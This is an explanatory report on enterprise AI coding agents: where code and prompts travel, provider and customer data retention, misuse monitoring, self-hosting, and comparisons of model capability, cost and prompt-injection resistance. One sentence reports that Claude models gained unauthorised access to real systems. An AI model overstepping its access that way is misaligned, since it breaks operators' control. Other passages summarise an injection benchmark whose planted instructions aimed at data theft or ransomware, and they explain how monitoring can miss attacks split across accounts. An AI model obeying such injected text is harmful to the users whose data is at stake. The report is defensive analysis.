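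Stored prompts and responses may not take up much space. If 50 developers' agents each send 200 requests a day and each request with its response takes 400 kilobytes, the company adds 4 gigabytes a day, or 120 gigabytes over 30 days. These figures are illustrative, and long sessions could produce much more. The customer now also has to staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, and that staff time may well cost more than the storage.

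### The case for and against provider-held data

Anthropic's security argument is persuasive on one point, that a system can't find a pattern across two sessions if nothing from the first remains when the second begins. Anthropic has reason to worry about its own models as well as malicious users. On 30 July, it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

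It is less clear that the provider needs to hold the data. In August, Anthropic called its retention plan essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests, but within a month it announced a system in which customers could hold the data instead. This suggests that the monitoring needs access to stored data but does not require Anthropic to store it.

Provider-held data still has some security advantages. An intruder who takes over a customer's cloud account might delete the stored conversations or the alerts about them, but a separate copy at Anthropic would survive. The same problem arises if the person misusing the model works on the security team that receives the alerts.

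Attacks that involve several companies are even harder to detect. If an attacker steals API keys from three customers and splits the work among them, each customer's storage contains only part of the attack. To find the whole pattern, the monitoring system would have to combine information from all three, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain whether EFS can do this. OpenAI could compare the categories of alerts from different accounts, but that only helps if each account's share of the attack triggers an alert.

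Customers have legal and contractual reasons not to let providers store their data. Companies told Anthropic that adding another vendor that stores their data can mean notifying all their customers and changing contracts. Some must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. A promise that only a few Anthropic employees can read flagged content isn't enough for these companies, because those employees may not be allowed to see it.

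The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, adds to the difficulty, though some reports overstate its effect. The law covers personal data and doesn't ban all storage of it, but CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* says that storing proprietary data violates its requirements. The Next Web more accurately describes provider-side retention as awkward to approve under the GDPR. A repository with no personal data may raise few GDPR questions but still contain trade secrets or a client's confidential code.

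OpenAI argues that customers can have both privacy and monitoring across requests. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia considers OpenAI's design feasible. Security teams have long worked with signals derived from data instead of the data itself. Gogia thinks the hard part is verifying that the system works as promised.

Even if a company promises that its employees can't read the data, its software may still be able to. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* explains that monitoring software has to decrypt content to examine it, wherever the content is stored. If the provider can change that software, the customer needs some way to check what the new version does with the decrypted text. As of that article, in early September, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its design.

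In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali discusses two technologies that could help. Confidential computing processes data in a protected area that the machine's operator can't normally inspect, and remote attestation lets an outsider check what software is running there. Tetali also lists unsolved difficulties, including software updates, appeals and deciding which parts of the system to trust. It is unclear from the talk's abstract whether Private Safety Processing uses either technology.

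### Detection rates and false alarms

Neither Anthropic's EFS announcement nor OpenAI's preview includes a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The attack on about 50 organisations is evidence that misuse across sessions happens, but it doesn't show how often cross-request monitoring would catch such misuse. Anthropic's announcement also includes praise from customers such as Wells Fargo, who are credible judges of whether the storage arrangements meet their needs, but their comments don't measure detection.

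When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic said that a new classifier blocked a jailbreak technique in over 99 percent of cases. That figure covers only the technique that had prompted the export controls, and it doesn't measure how well a system links harmless-looking requests.

False alarms matter more when customers have to investigate every alert. Suppose a company has 500 developers, and the system wrongly flags one developer's activity in every 1,000 developer-days. That produces 125 false alarms over a working year of 250 days. If there is one real attack a year and the system catches it, fewer than 1 percent of the alerts are real. At an hour per alert, the false alarms take about three working weeks to investigate. These figures are guesses, but they show how a system with a low false-alarm rate can still produce alerts that are almost all false.

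A company in the EFS beta can record how many Safety Cases its staff confirm as real misuse. This measures how trustworthy the alerts are, but not how many attacks the system misses. To estimate that, the company could agree on a test with the provider in which staff split a simulated attack across several sessions and accounts. It should also run the same test with only single-request checks to learn how much the cross-request monitoring adds.

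### Whether customer-held data counts as zero retention

Both companies describe customer-held storage as compatible with ZDR, which is reasonable if "zero" refers to what the provider keeps. However, the customer still stores the prompts and responses, whereas under ordinary ZDR there may be no central copy.

OpenAI's planned option to store encrypted content on its own servers fits the term ZDR even less well, because OpenAI would hold the data even if its staff couldn't read it. In its preview, OpenAI reserves the ZDR label for content on infrastructure the customer controls, so a customer who needs ZDR should check which option it has.

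Customer-held storage can conflict with the customer's promises to others. A consultancy might agree to delete a client's source code as soon as a project ends. If its agents used EFS, parts of that code could remain in the consultancy's monitoring storage for weeks afterward. The consultancy would need either the client's agreement or a model that doesn't require the stored data.

The storage is also a new target for attackers because it may contain source code and command output from every developer's sessions, including any passwords that tests printed. The security team needs access to investigate alerts, but the coding agents don't, so their cloud credentials shouldn't grant it.

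Courts may be able to demand the data too. In the New York Times case, the preservation order didn't cover API traffic under ZDR, which OpenAI had never stored. A company that keeps its own prompts loses that protection if someone sues the company itself. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither provider had addressed whether a court could also demand customer-held data in a lawsuit against the provider. Companies that chose ZDR mainly to limit legal disclosure should get advice on this before they turn on customer-held storage.

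## Deciding where the agent and the model run

Retention terms apply to code that has reached another company's servers. A company can also change which servers its code reaches through two separate decisions: where the agent's commands run and where the model runs. Running commands on company machines keeps the full repository, build files and internal passwords there, but the harness still has to send the model every file it works on.

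### Six arrangements

Suppose the agent from the failing-test example opens a source file, `checkout.js`, and runs `npm test`. The table shows the path that the file's contents and the test output take to the model.

| Arrangement | Path to the model | Boundaries the code crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Local agent with the vendor's API | Laptop → model vendor | Company to model vendor |
| Vendor-hosted agent | Code host → agent vendor's virtual machine → model | Code host to agent vendor, with the whole repository; agent vendor to model provider, if they are different companies |
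| Customer-hosted agent with a remote model | Company server → model provider, in some products through the agent vendor | Company to model provider; company to agent vendor, in some products |
| Model through a cloud platform | Laptop → cloud provider's model service | Company to cloud provider; cloud provider to model vendor, if the terms allow it |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | Laptop → company's model server | None, if the company owns the server |
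| Air-gapped system | Workstation → model server on the same isolated network | None |

A local Claude Code session calls the model API directly, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code for Enterprise*. A vendor-hosted agent exposes more code, because the vendor's machine clones the whole repository before the model reads any of it. But a bad command then damages a disposable machine instead of the developer's laptop.

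The agent can stay on the laptop while a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock runs the model, but the agent's vendor may still receive some data. According to a May 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Data policies*, Claude Code's satisfaction surveys are on by default with every model provider, though the ratings contain no code. The Claude desktop app can also send telemetry to Anthropic when the model runs elsewhere, unless an administrator turns it off.

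An open-weight model on a rented server still runs on a machine that an outside hosting company controls. Encrypting the connection to that machine doesn't protect the code while the model is processing it.

### What customer-hosted products leave with the vendor

Several vendors now let customers run part of a cloud agent on their own machines. The products have similar names but move different parts.

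| | Claude Code self-hosted environments | Cursor Self-Hosted Machines | Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Public beta for Team and Enterprise plans | Shared pools need an Enterprise plan | Private beta since 12 November 2026 |
| What the customer runs | Claude Code sessions and their commands | Commands and file edits | The harness, commands, credentials and session history |
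| What the vendor runs | The session queue, the web interface and, by default, the model | The harness and access to the model | The model, unless the customer uses a cloud platform |
| Who stores the conversation | Anthropic | Cursor's retention terms apply | The customer |

In a self-hosted Claude Code environment, Anthropic puts the developer's request in a queue. A program inside the company's network, called a runner, collects the request, clones the repository and starts Claude Code. The repository and build files stay on the company's machine, but prompts, responses and tool results go to Anthropic, which stores the transcript so the developer can resume the session from another device.

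Sending model requests to Bedrock doesn't avoid this, because the session still streams the conversation to Anthropic. `checkout.js` then reaches Amazon as well as Anthropic.

Cursor's *Self-Hosted Machines* describes the company's equivalent as "not an on-prem product". Cursor's harness plans each step and sends a tool call to a worker program on the customer's machine. The worker opens `checkout.js` or runs the tests, then returns the result to Cursor for the next model request. A June 2026 copy of Cursor's documentation, archived on Tech Dev Notes (2026), lists file reads, diffs and command output among the data sent to Cursor.

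Cursor says it doesn't store customers' raw code and secrets on its own infrastructure, but it still receives whatever the agent reads. Two other details need checking:

- Cursor's servers make the calls to MCP servers that use HTTP. An MCP server that runs as a command on the worker can reach the private network directly.
- Cursor says build artifacts stay on the customer's machine, but the worker needs access to an Amazon storage address for "artifact uploads". A customer should ask what those uploads contain.

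Both products use only outgoing connections, so the company doesn't have to open its firewall to the vendor. Instructions still come back over those connections, so someone who took over a developer's account could start commands on a machine inside the network. The worker therefore needs a sandbox and limited credentials. Cursor's *Team Pools* recommends Cursor-managed agents for most teams, even those that need access to a private network.

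### Anthropic's self-hosted Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's platform for agents that work unattended, for example on broken builds. In May 2026, Anthropic let customers run the agents' sandboxes themselves. *New in Claude Managed Agents* said that code execution, sensitive files and data would stay within the customer's "enterprise perimeter".

That description was too broad, because the harness still ran at Anthropic and any file contents the agent read went there too. Anthropic's *Reference* says that hosted Managed Agents aren't eligible for zero data retention (ZDR), even with self-hosted sandboxes, because transcripts remain until the customer deletes them. Customers could also rent their sandboxes from companies such as Cloudflare, but doing so added another outside party.

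Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) says the November version also moves the harness, credentials and session history. The customer runs a server, a PostgreSQL database and the workers that carry out commands. When the agent opens `checkout.js`, the worker returns the contents to the server, which saves them in the database. The server then sends the conversation to Anthropic, to a cloud platform or to the customer's gateway. KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no remote access to the server or its logs.

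The main privacy gain is that a company with a zero-data-retention agreement can now use Managed Agents without leaving transcripts at Anthropic, because the agreement covers the model requests and the company stores the rest. The model still runs outside the company's network (Pogorelec, 2026, *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*).

Vonk (2026), in *Self-hosted Managed Agents*, found two behaviours in the documentation that the announcement omits. Both apply when requests go directly to Anthropic's API:

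- Each request carries identifiers for the session, agent and environment. They contain no names or code, but no setting turns them off.
- If a safety classifier refuses a request, another Claude model may answer it without any notice. Setting `inference.model_fallback` to `false` prevents this.

Vonk read the documentation but didn't run the beta, so nobody should treat this as a measurement of what the server sends.

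The customer also takes over work that Anthropic used to do. The server never deletes sessions based on age, so a company's source code stays there indefinitely unless the company sets a deletion policy. The agent's shell has all the rights of the worker process, and only the container or virtual machine around the worker confines it. According to KIberblick, teams with different levels of trust need separate installations.

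The self-hosted version lacks some features, including webhooks, scheduled deployments and the Files API, and customers can't transfer existing agents or sessions to it. Customers may also have only eight hours to act if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software, according to a New Stack report cited in *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you* (Owen, 2026). A company without night-time staff should check this second-hand claim against the terms before signing.

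### Private endpoints and customer-held keys

A private endpoint gives an outside service an address on the company's private network. Requests to the model then avoid the public internet, and the company can block all other outgoing traffic from the agent's machines. The provider still receives and decrypts the requests. Anthropic says private endpoints may be available for Claude Code through the customer's cloud provider.

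Cursor also offers a private connection in the other direction, from its cloud to a company's internal code host. Its managed agents can connect through AWS PrivateLink, Amazon's private connection service. This protects the connection and keeps the code host off the public internet, but the code still goes to Cursor.

Customer-held encryption keys protect stored data. A company that controls the key to its saved transcripts can make them unreadable by withdrawing it, including copies in the provider's backups. The keys don't hide a request from the service that runs the model, because an ordinary model needs readable text. They also add no protection for requests that the provider never stores.

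### What a model gateway adds and exposes

A gateway holds the credential for the model provider and forwards permitted requests from developers who have signed in to it. Without one, every laptop may need a credential for the provider. The gateway can also limit spending, block certain models, or send work on a confidential repository to a model on the company's own hardware. If another company hosts the gateway, that company receives the code too.

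A gateway makes it easier to revoke one developer's access, but its credential is much more valuable than any developer's. CraftedSignal's *Amazon Bedrock* describes attackers using stolen long-term AWS keys to run expensive models on Bedrock at the owner's expense. With a stolen gateway key, an attacker could spend the whole company's budget, and the provider's records might show every request under the same account. Credentials that expire within hours limit how long an attacker can use a stolen copy.

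The gateway's logs are a second target. If the gateway saves full prompts, one database collects source code, command output and probably passwords from every team. CraftedSignal's *AWS Bedrock Claude* includes a detection rule for passwords and API keys in prompts. A company could have ZDR with its provider and still build a large archive of the same data. For billing and capacity planning, the gateway only needs to log the user, model, time and size of each request. A company that needs full prompts to investigate misuse should store them separately, let fewer people read them and set a deletion date.

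An attacker who controls the gateway can also change the model's replies. The harness carries out the tool calls in those replies, so the attacker could insert a harmful command for every connected agent to run. Local command rules and sandboxes still apply, so they are worth keeping even when all traffic passes through a trusted gateway.

If the usual provider is down and the gateway automatically fails over to another, the code goes to a company with different retention terms. A confidential project is safer with a gateway that returns an error instead.

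### How Bedrock's retention modes work

Amazon Bedrock runs models from several companies on Amazon's servers. In April 2026, AWS said that Bedrock didn't store prompts or responses, share them with model providers or let people review them. Many companies chose Bedrock for that reason. The terms for the strongest Claude models changed when Fable 5 arrived in June, and Bedrock customers now have to choose a retention mode.

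AWS's *Data retention*, as of November 2026, describes four modes in order of how much they permit:

| Mode | What the customer permits |
|---|---|
| `none` | No storage of prompts or responses |
| `default` | Whatever storage the model's own policy requires, without sharing content with its maker |
| `aws_review` | Storage and human review by AWS, for models whose makers require it |
| `provider_data_share` | The same as `aws_review` in practice; AWS keeps this older mode but no longer shares content under it |

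A fifth value, `inherit`, means that no choice has been made at that level. Bedrock uses the project's mode if there is one, then the account's, then the model's default. Let *e* be the resulting mode and *r*(*m*) the least permissive mode that model *m* accepts. Then:

*m* is available ⇔ *e* ≥ *r*(*m*)

where `none` < `default` < `aws_review` < `provider_data_share`.

Suppose a company sets its account to `none` but sets one trial project to `aws_review`. Fable 5.2 requires `aws_review`, so it works in the trial project. A project set to `inherit` takes the account's mode, `none`, so Bedrock refuses the request. The model's status is "unavailable" on the `bedrock-mantle` endpoint, while the request fails with a `ValidationException` on the older `bedrock-runtime` endpoint.

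This failure protects the company's choice, but a developer could mistake it for an outage. Raising the whole account to `aws_review` is the wrong fix because it makes the exception too broad. Projects can keep the exception narrow, but they work only on `bedrock-mantle`, so a team whose agent uses `bedrock-runtime` needs a separate AWS account.

Raising a project's mode to `aws_review` doesn't make AWS store data from models that accept `none`, such as Claude Opus 4.8. Each model's `allowed_modes` field lists the modes it accepts. Customers can also use this field to check whether they have special ZDR approval for Fable, because AWS adds `none` for approved accounts.

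The setting applies to one AWS region at a time. If a customer lets Bedrock process requests in other regions, any retained data stays in the region that processed the request. An auditor who checks only the company's home region could miss a different setting and stored data in other regions.

### Fable 5 at launch and the rules since

When Fable 5 launched on 9 June, Bedrock customers could use it only in `provider_data_share` mode. If a request included code from `checkout.js`, that code went from the laptop to AWS, and Anthropic could then access it for 30 days, with possible human review. AWS told customers that once they opted in, their data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

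According to Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock*, Anthropic gave a different account in a support article, which said the retained data stayed in the customer's AWS environment. Securosis suggests that both accounts could be true if Anthropic's systems and reviewers read the data where it is stored at AWS.

Securosis also criticises how AWS introduced the change. Anyone with a suitable key could change the whole account's mode with one API call, and security teams had no advance notice. The call appeared in AWS's audit logs under `bedrock-mantle.amazonaws.com`, a source that many monitoring tools did not watch.

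AWS changed the arrangement within three months, introducing `aws_review` in its 7 September roundup (AWS, 2026). In this mode, Amazon's staff do any human review and the data stays inside AWS. As of November, Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 all use this mode, and AWS keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days. According to the retention documentation, AWS may review any request to these models, but elsewhere AWS says it limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged.

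Accounts that use `provider_data_share` still work, but AWS recommends `aws_review`. Switching is worthwhile because the older setting permits data sharing, even though AWS doesn't use that permission today.

To restore zero retention, an organisation can apply a service control policy, an AWS rule for all its accounts, that forbids any mode except `none`, as InfoQ recommended in June. But the policy only blocks new changes, so an administrator must first find every account, project and region with a more permissive mode and reset it to `none`.

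Amazon's data-retention terms vary by service and model. AWS keeps flagged traffic to OpenAI's proprietary models on Bedrock for up to 30 days, though eligible customers can request zero data retention. ConductAtlas, which tracks contract changes, reports that since September the terms for Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, have allowed retention and possible human review with certain models. According to AWS (2026), Fable 5.1's retention and review policies apply even in GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for US government work.

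### Does "private" mean that no outside party sees the code?

Coding agents described as "private" or "inside your perimeter" usually still send code to the model provider. In the products above, those terms can refer to the network connection, the machine that runs commands or the place that stores transcripts. In every arrangement with a remote model, the provider still processes the code. ZDR limits storage and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can move monitored data to the customer's cloud, but neither stops the code from reaching the provider's servers.

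A company's promise of complete privacy to its clients can be true if it runs an open-weight model on its own hardware. The promise stops being true if an MCP server sends a file to an outside ticket tracker, or if `npm test` uploads its results to a reporting service. Remote technical support and outside backup companies can also get access to prompts in the server's logs. The company therefore has to check these connections as well as where the model runs.

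### Running without any outside connection

An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside world, so even a misconfigured tool can't upload data directly. But people still need to bring in software and take out finished work. Each transfer could bring in malicious code or leak confidential files, so the organisation has to control removable drives and inspect everything transferred.

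**Updates.** Automatic updates don't work on an isolated network, so someone has to download each new harness and model on a connected machine, check the files against the publisher's checksums, scan them and carry them over. Security fixes arrive late unless someone has the job of looking for them. Model files need care because some formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code when a program loads them. The safetensors format stores only the model's data.

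The internal mirror must contain every package the project uses, including indirect dependencies, and any prebuilt programs that installation scripts normally download. If the agent decides a fix needs a new library, it has to wait for the next transfer. The agent also can't search the web, so teams need local copies of the documentation it needs.

**Hardware.** A model with *P* parameters stored at *b* bits each needs about *Pb*/8 bytes for its parameters. A 100-billion-parameter model at 8 bits therefore needs 100 GB. The server also needs memory for each active session. In a common model design, the amount per token of text, where a token is a word or part of one, is:

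2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The model's key-value heads store information about earlier text. With 60 layers, 8 such heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token takes 245,760 bytes of memory. One session with 100,000 tokens takes about 25 GB, and ten separate sessions take about 246 GB, more than twice as much as the model itself. These figures are illustrative, and some model designs need much less. But a server that runs the model well for one developer may be far too small for a team whose agents all work on large repositories.

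**Licences.** Some open-weight model licences restrict commercial use or set terms for large companies, and a new version of a model may have a different licence from the last. The organisation should keep the licence text with the downloaded files. It should also test any commercial tools offline, because any that regularly contact a licence server may stop working.

**Monitoring.** Customers who self-host Managed Agents are already responsible for updates, hardening and spotting unusual use. An air-gapped organisation must do all of this itself. No outside provider can monitor its traffic for stolen credentials or other misuse, so it needs its own logs of prompts and tool calls, and someone to investigate them. It may also lose model reviewers such as auto mode, whose classifier is a Claude model, and have to run a local replacement or return to manual approval.

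In exchange, no outside company can remotely switch off a downloaded model. Bedrock customers lost access to Fable 5 for about three weeks during the export-control suspension in June, according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). A downloaded model would have kept running, although the organisation would still have had to follow the law and the model's licence.

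An air gap makes sense for classified work or code that a contract forbids any outside company from processing. For most other projects, an air gap uses a lot of staff time to remove a risk that ZDR and strict network limits already reduce. It also doesn't stop an agent from deleting files or damaging a database on the isolated network, so the agent still needs a sandbox there.

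## Choosing one model or letting users choose

An organisation has to decide which models its developers may use, as well as where its agents and models may run. It can approve one model for everyone, approve a short list, or let developers choose freely and use their own API keys. With this last option, often called bring-your-own-key, a developer opens an account with a model provider and enters that account's API key in the coding agent. The provider bills the developer's account and applies that account's terms.

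### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a public closed model had scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, and counts the days since. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and the lag grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out.

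Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the general gap at about four months in September. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag on security tasks. Even so, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) judged in August that Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

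The gap varies widely between kinds of task, which a single figure does not show. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with other models on public benchmarks and on private tests drawn from its own businesses. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved on the first attempt.

| Test | Ergo (open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
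| AI SWE, Amazon's private coding test | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Ultra Long Horizon, also private | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 72.6 |
| DeepSWE, public | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, public | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 65.2 |

Both open-weight models beat Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, but on Amazon's longest tasks Opus solved about three times as many as Ergo. A team may therefore lose little by hosting its own model if it uses agents for small fixes, but it would lose a lot if it leaves them to work alone for hours. Among the closed models, Opus leads on AI SWE and Fable on the longest tasks, so a company that approves only one of them gives up the stronger model for some work.

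Amazon sells Ergo and ran most of these tests itself. It kept its private tasks out of training, but they may still resemble the work it had in mind when it trained the model. Ergo does less well in an outside ranking, the Agent Arena Index, which places it fourth among open models and 32nd overall, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon's Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026).

### Resistance to prompt injection

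*FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, measures how often prompt injection succeeds against models. It takes office tasks from an existing benchmark and adds hostile instructions based on real attacks. These injected attacks were meant to steal data, install ransomware or tamper with systems. The table shows ten of the 22 models tested.

| Model | Weights | Attacks that succeeded |
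|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed | 2.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 10.0% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Open | 30.0% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 33.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 50.0% |
| Beam 1.0 | Open | 72.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | 91.4% |

The best closed models resist these attacks far better than any open-weight model in the table, but being closed doesn't guarantee resistance, as Grok 4.5's results show. A newer version can also be less resistant. Many more attacks succeeded against Kimi K3.1 Pro than against Kimi K3, even though K3.1 Pro is Moonshot's stronger model. The margins of error, about seven points each, are too small to explain the difference. A company should therefore repeat its injection tests before each model upgrade.

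PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and designed these to succeed against leading models, so the percentages don't predict how often an ordinary web page will hijack an agent. The tasks involve office work rather than coding, and the ranking doesn't include Ergo or Opus 5.5.

Even a model that falls for only 10 percent of attacks has a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of failing at least once in five independent attempts. For a model that falls for 50 percent, the chance is 97 percent. Both models need a sandbox and network limits, but the second relies on them for almost all of its protection. If developers can choose their own model, the company doesn't know which of these they are running, so it has to design its sandbox for the most vulnerable one.

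### What a solved task costs

Amazon reports that Ergo cost an average of $1.41 per task on AI SWE. AWS says this was a tenth of Opus 5.5's cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), so an Opus attempt cost about $14. However, Ergo fails more often, and somebody has to identify the failures.

Let *c* be the cost of one attempt, *p* the chance that it succeeds and *r* the cost of checking it. If the team retries until an attempt succeeds, and each retry has the same independent chance, it needs 1/*p* attempts on average. Then:

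cost per solved task = (*c* + *r*)/*p*

Take one Opus attempt as 1 unit and round the pass rates to 85 and 65 percent. If checking is free, a solved task costs 1/0.85 = 1.18 units with Opus and 0.1/0.65 = 0.15 units with Ergo. With checking, the two models cost the same when:

(1 + *r*)/0.85 = (0.1 + *r*)/0.65

This gives *r* ≈ 2.8 units, which is about $40, or 24 minutes of a developer's time at $100 an hour. Above that, Opus is cheaper, because checking Ergo's extra failures costs more than its lower price saves.

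| Checking time per attempt | Cost per solved task, Opus 5.5 | Cost per solved task, Ergo |
|---|---|---|
| None | $17 | $2 |
| 10 minutes | $36 | $28 |
| 30 minutes | $75 | $79 |
| 60 minutes | $134 | $156 |

Ergo is much cheaper when an automated test suite can tell whether the work is right, but Opus can easily be better value when a senior developer has to read every change closely.

The assumption of independent retries favours Ergo, because a model that fails a task that is too hard for it will probably fail again. Suppose, at the other extreme, that Ergo always fails the same 35 percent of tasks, that Opus solves everything Ergo can, and that the team sends each of Ergo's failures to Opus once. Trying Ergo first then costs 0.1 + *r* + 0.35(1 + *r*) units per task, compared with 1 + *r* for Opus alone. Opus alone is cheaper once *r* exceeds about 1.6 units, or 13 minutes of checking.

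The price difference also varies with the job. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien gave both models the same podcast transcript to turn into titles, links and a summary. Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35 and Opus cost $1.04, so Opus was three to five times as expensive, not ten times. Ergo used 23 percent more output tokens but produced a shorter result. It also included a personal topic about the guest without asking, whereas Opus asked first. This was one run of one non-coding task, but it suggests that models shouldn't be compared by token price alone. With Bien's price ratios and Amazon's pass rates, the break-even point falls to between 1.8 and 2.4 units.

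The result changes more on long tasks. On Amazon's Ultra Long Horizon test, Ergo passes 20.5 percent of tasks and Opus passes 60.1 percent. If Ergo still cost a tenth as much as Opus on that test, Opus would become cheaper once checking cost more than about 0.4 units. On DeepSWE, Ergo has the higher pass rate, so Opus would never become cheaper at these prices.

The formula leaves out several other costs:

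- **Bad work that passes the check.** A faulty change that reaches customers can cost far more than a failed attempt. Amazon's own code-quality test gave Ergo 32.1 and Opus 49.6, so Ergo's changes may also take longer to review.
- **Waiting.** AWS says Ergo finished tasks about 3.5 times as fast, which makes an average of 14 minutes against roughly 50. Even with its extra retries, Ergo would usually finish first.
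- **Hosting.** The $1.41 doesn't cover running Ergo on the company's own hardware. With 1.1 trillion parameters, the model needs about 550 GB of memory at 4 bits each, before any memory for sessions. If suitable servers cost $20,000 a month and developers made 2,000 attempts, each attempt would cost $10. A solved task would then cost about $15 before checking, close to the price with Opus. The server costs are invented, but a company with light use should do this calculation before buying hardware.

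Self-hosting may also be slow to set up. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), companies can run Ergo with common software, but it's unclear how easy this will be at first. Amazon's advertised speeds come from its own chips.

### The case for one approved model

A company that uses one model from one provider negotiates one contract. Its lawyers can check the retention terms once, and its administrators can make sure every developer logs in to the organisation those terms cover. The security team can test one combination of model, harness and sandbox.

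When developers bring their own API keys, the company loses most of these controls. Its zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreement doesn't cover a developer's personal account, and a developer who leaves keeps the account and any prompts stored in it. The company can't search those records after an incident or cancel the key.

Monitoring for misuse also works better when one provider handles all of a company's activity. If fifty developers use fifty accounts with six providers, each provider handles only part of it, and the company may have no logs at all.

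A company's approval of a model should also name the host, because the same model can be configured differently on each one. Two days after Ergo's release, ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine hosts selling it. Featherless limited a session to 262,000 tokens, while Bedrock allowed about a million. Several hosts compress the parameters to 4 bits, which can change a model's answers. An agent could pass the company's tests on one host and lose the start of a long session on another.

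### Depending on one supplier

The main argument against approving only one model is that someone else can cut off access to it. In June 2026, export controls made Fable 5 unavailable for about three weeks. A company that had approved only Fable had to stop using coding agents or approve a replacement with little time to test it.

A model can also remain on sale under terms a customer can't accept. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the new data-retention rule. Prices can rise too, and a team that has built its instructions and tests around one model can't easily refuse an increase.

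Short outages are more common than withdrawals. ModelIndex.ai listed uptime for Ergo as 97.8 percent on Bedrock, or about 16 hours of downtime in a 30-day month, and 99.5 percent on another host, Io Net. If their failures were independent, both would be down at the same time for about five minutes a month. The figures come from launch week, and a fault in shared software could stop both, but a second host clearly helps. Closed models are often available from fewer hosts.

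A provider can also substitute another model without withdrawing the first. *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts and sent others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a coding benchmark, the fallback rate was 100 percent. A company that tests Fable's resistance to prompt injection may therefore be testing a mixture of two models. Some software, such as self-hosted Managed Agents, lets the customer turn this fallback off and get an error instead. Where that isn't possible, logs should record which model answered, if the provider reports it.

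Open weights reduce some of these risks. Nobody can remotely delete a downloaded copy, and a company can move it to another host, but the licence still applies. Ergo is free to run or modify under its licence, but The Rundown AI notes that a company selling it as a service needs a separate agreement with Amazon if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months. That could reduce the number of hosts.

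Customising a model also makes it harder to replace. DoorDash told US investigators that replacing one Chinese model in a larger system could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had never paid the model's developer, so its dependence didn't come from a contract.

### Chinese models and the House report

DoorDash's estimate comes from a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. Their Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the report on 20 November. They compare Chinese open-weight models to Huawei's network equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it.

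The chairs argue that models could be harder to remove than equipment, because anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. They also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. They cite new licences that require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, and reports that Beijing may limit foreign use of China's strongest models. They warn that users can come to depend on a model that costs little at first, then find it expensive and difficult to stop using.

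According to the same report, companies adopt these models anyway because they are cheap, customers can adapt them, and they perform close to the best American systems. The chairs acknowledged that American developers had no open-weight alternative that matched them on all three. Amazon released Ergo 11 days later, which weakens that point. On AI SWE, Ergo solved more tasks than Kimi K3.1 Pro and cost $1.41 per task against Kimi's $1.58. But Kimi was ahead on both public coding tests in the table above, and on Raschka's measure Ergo is about three months further behind the closed models than Kimi.

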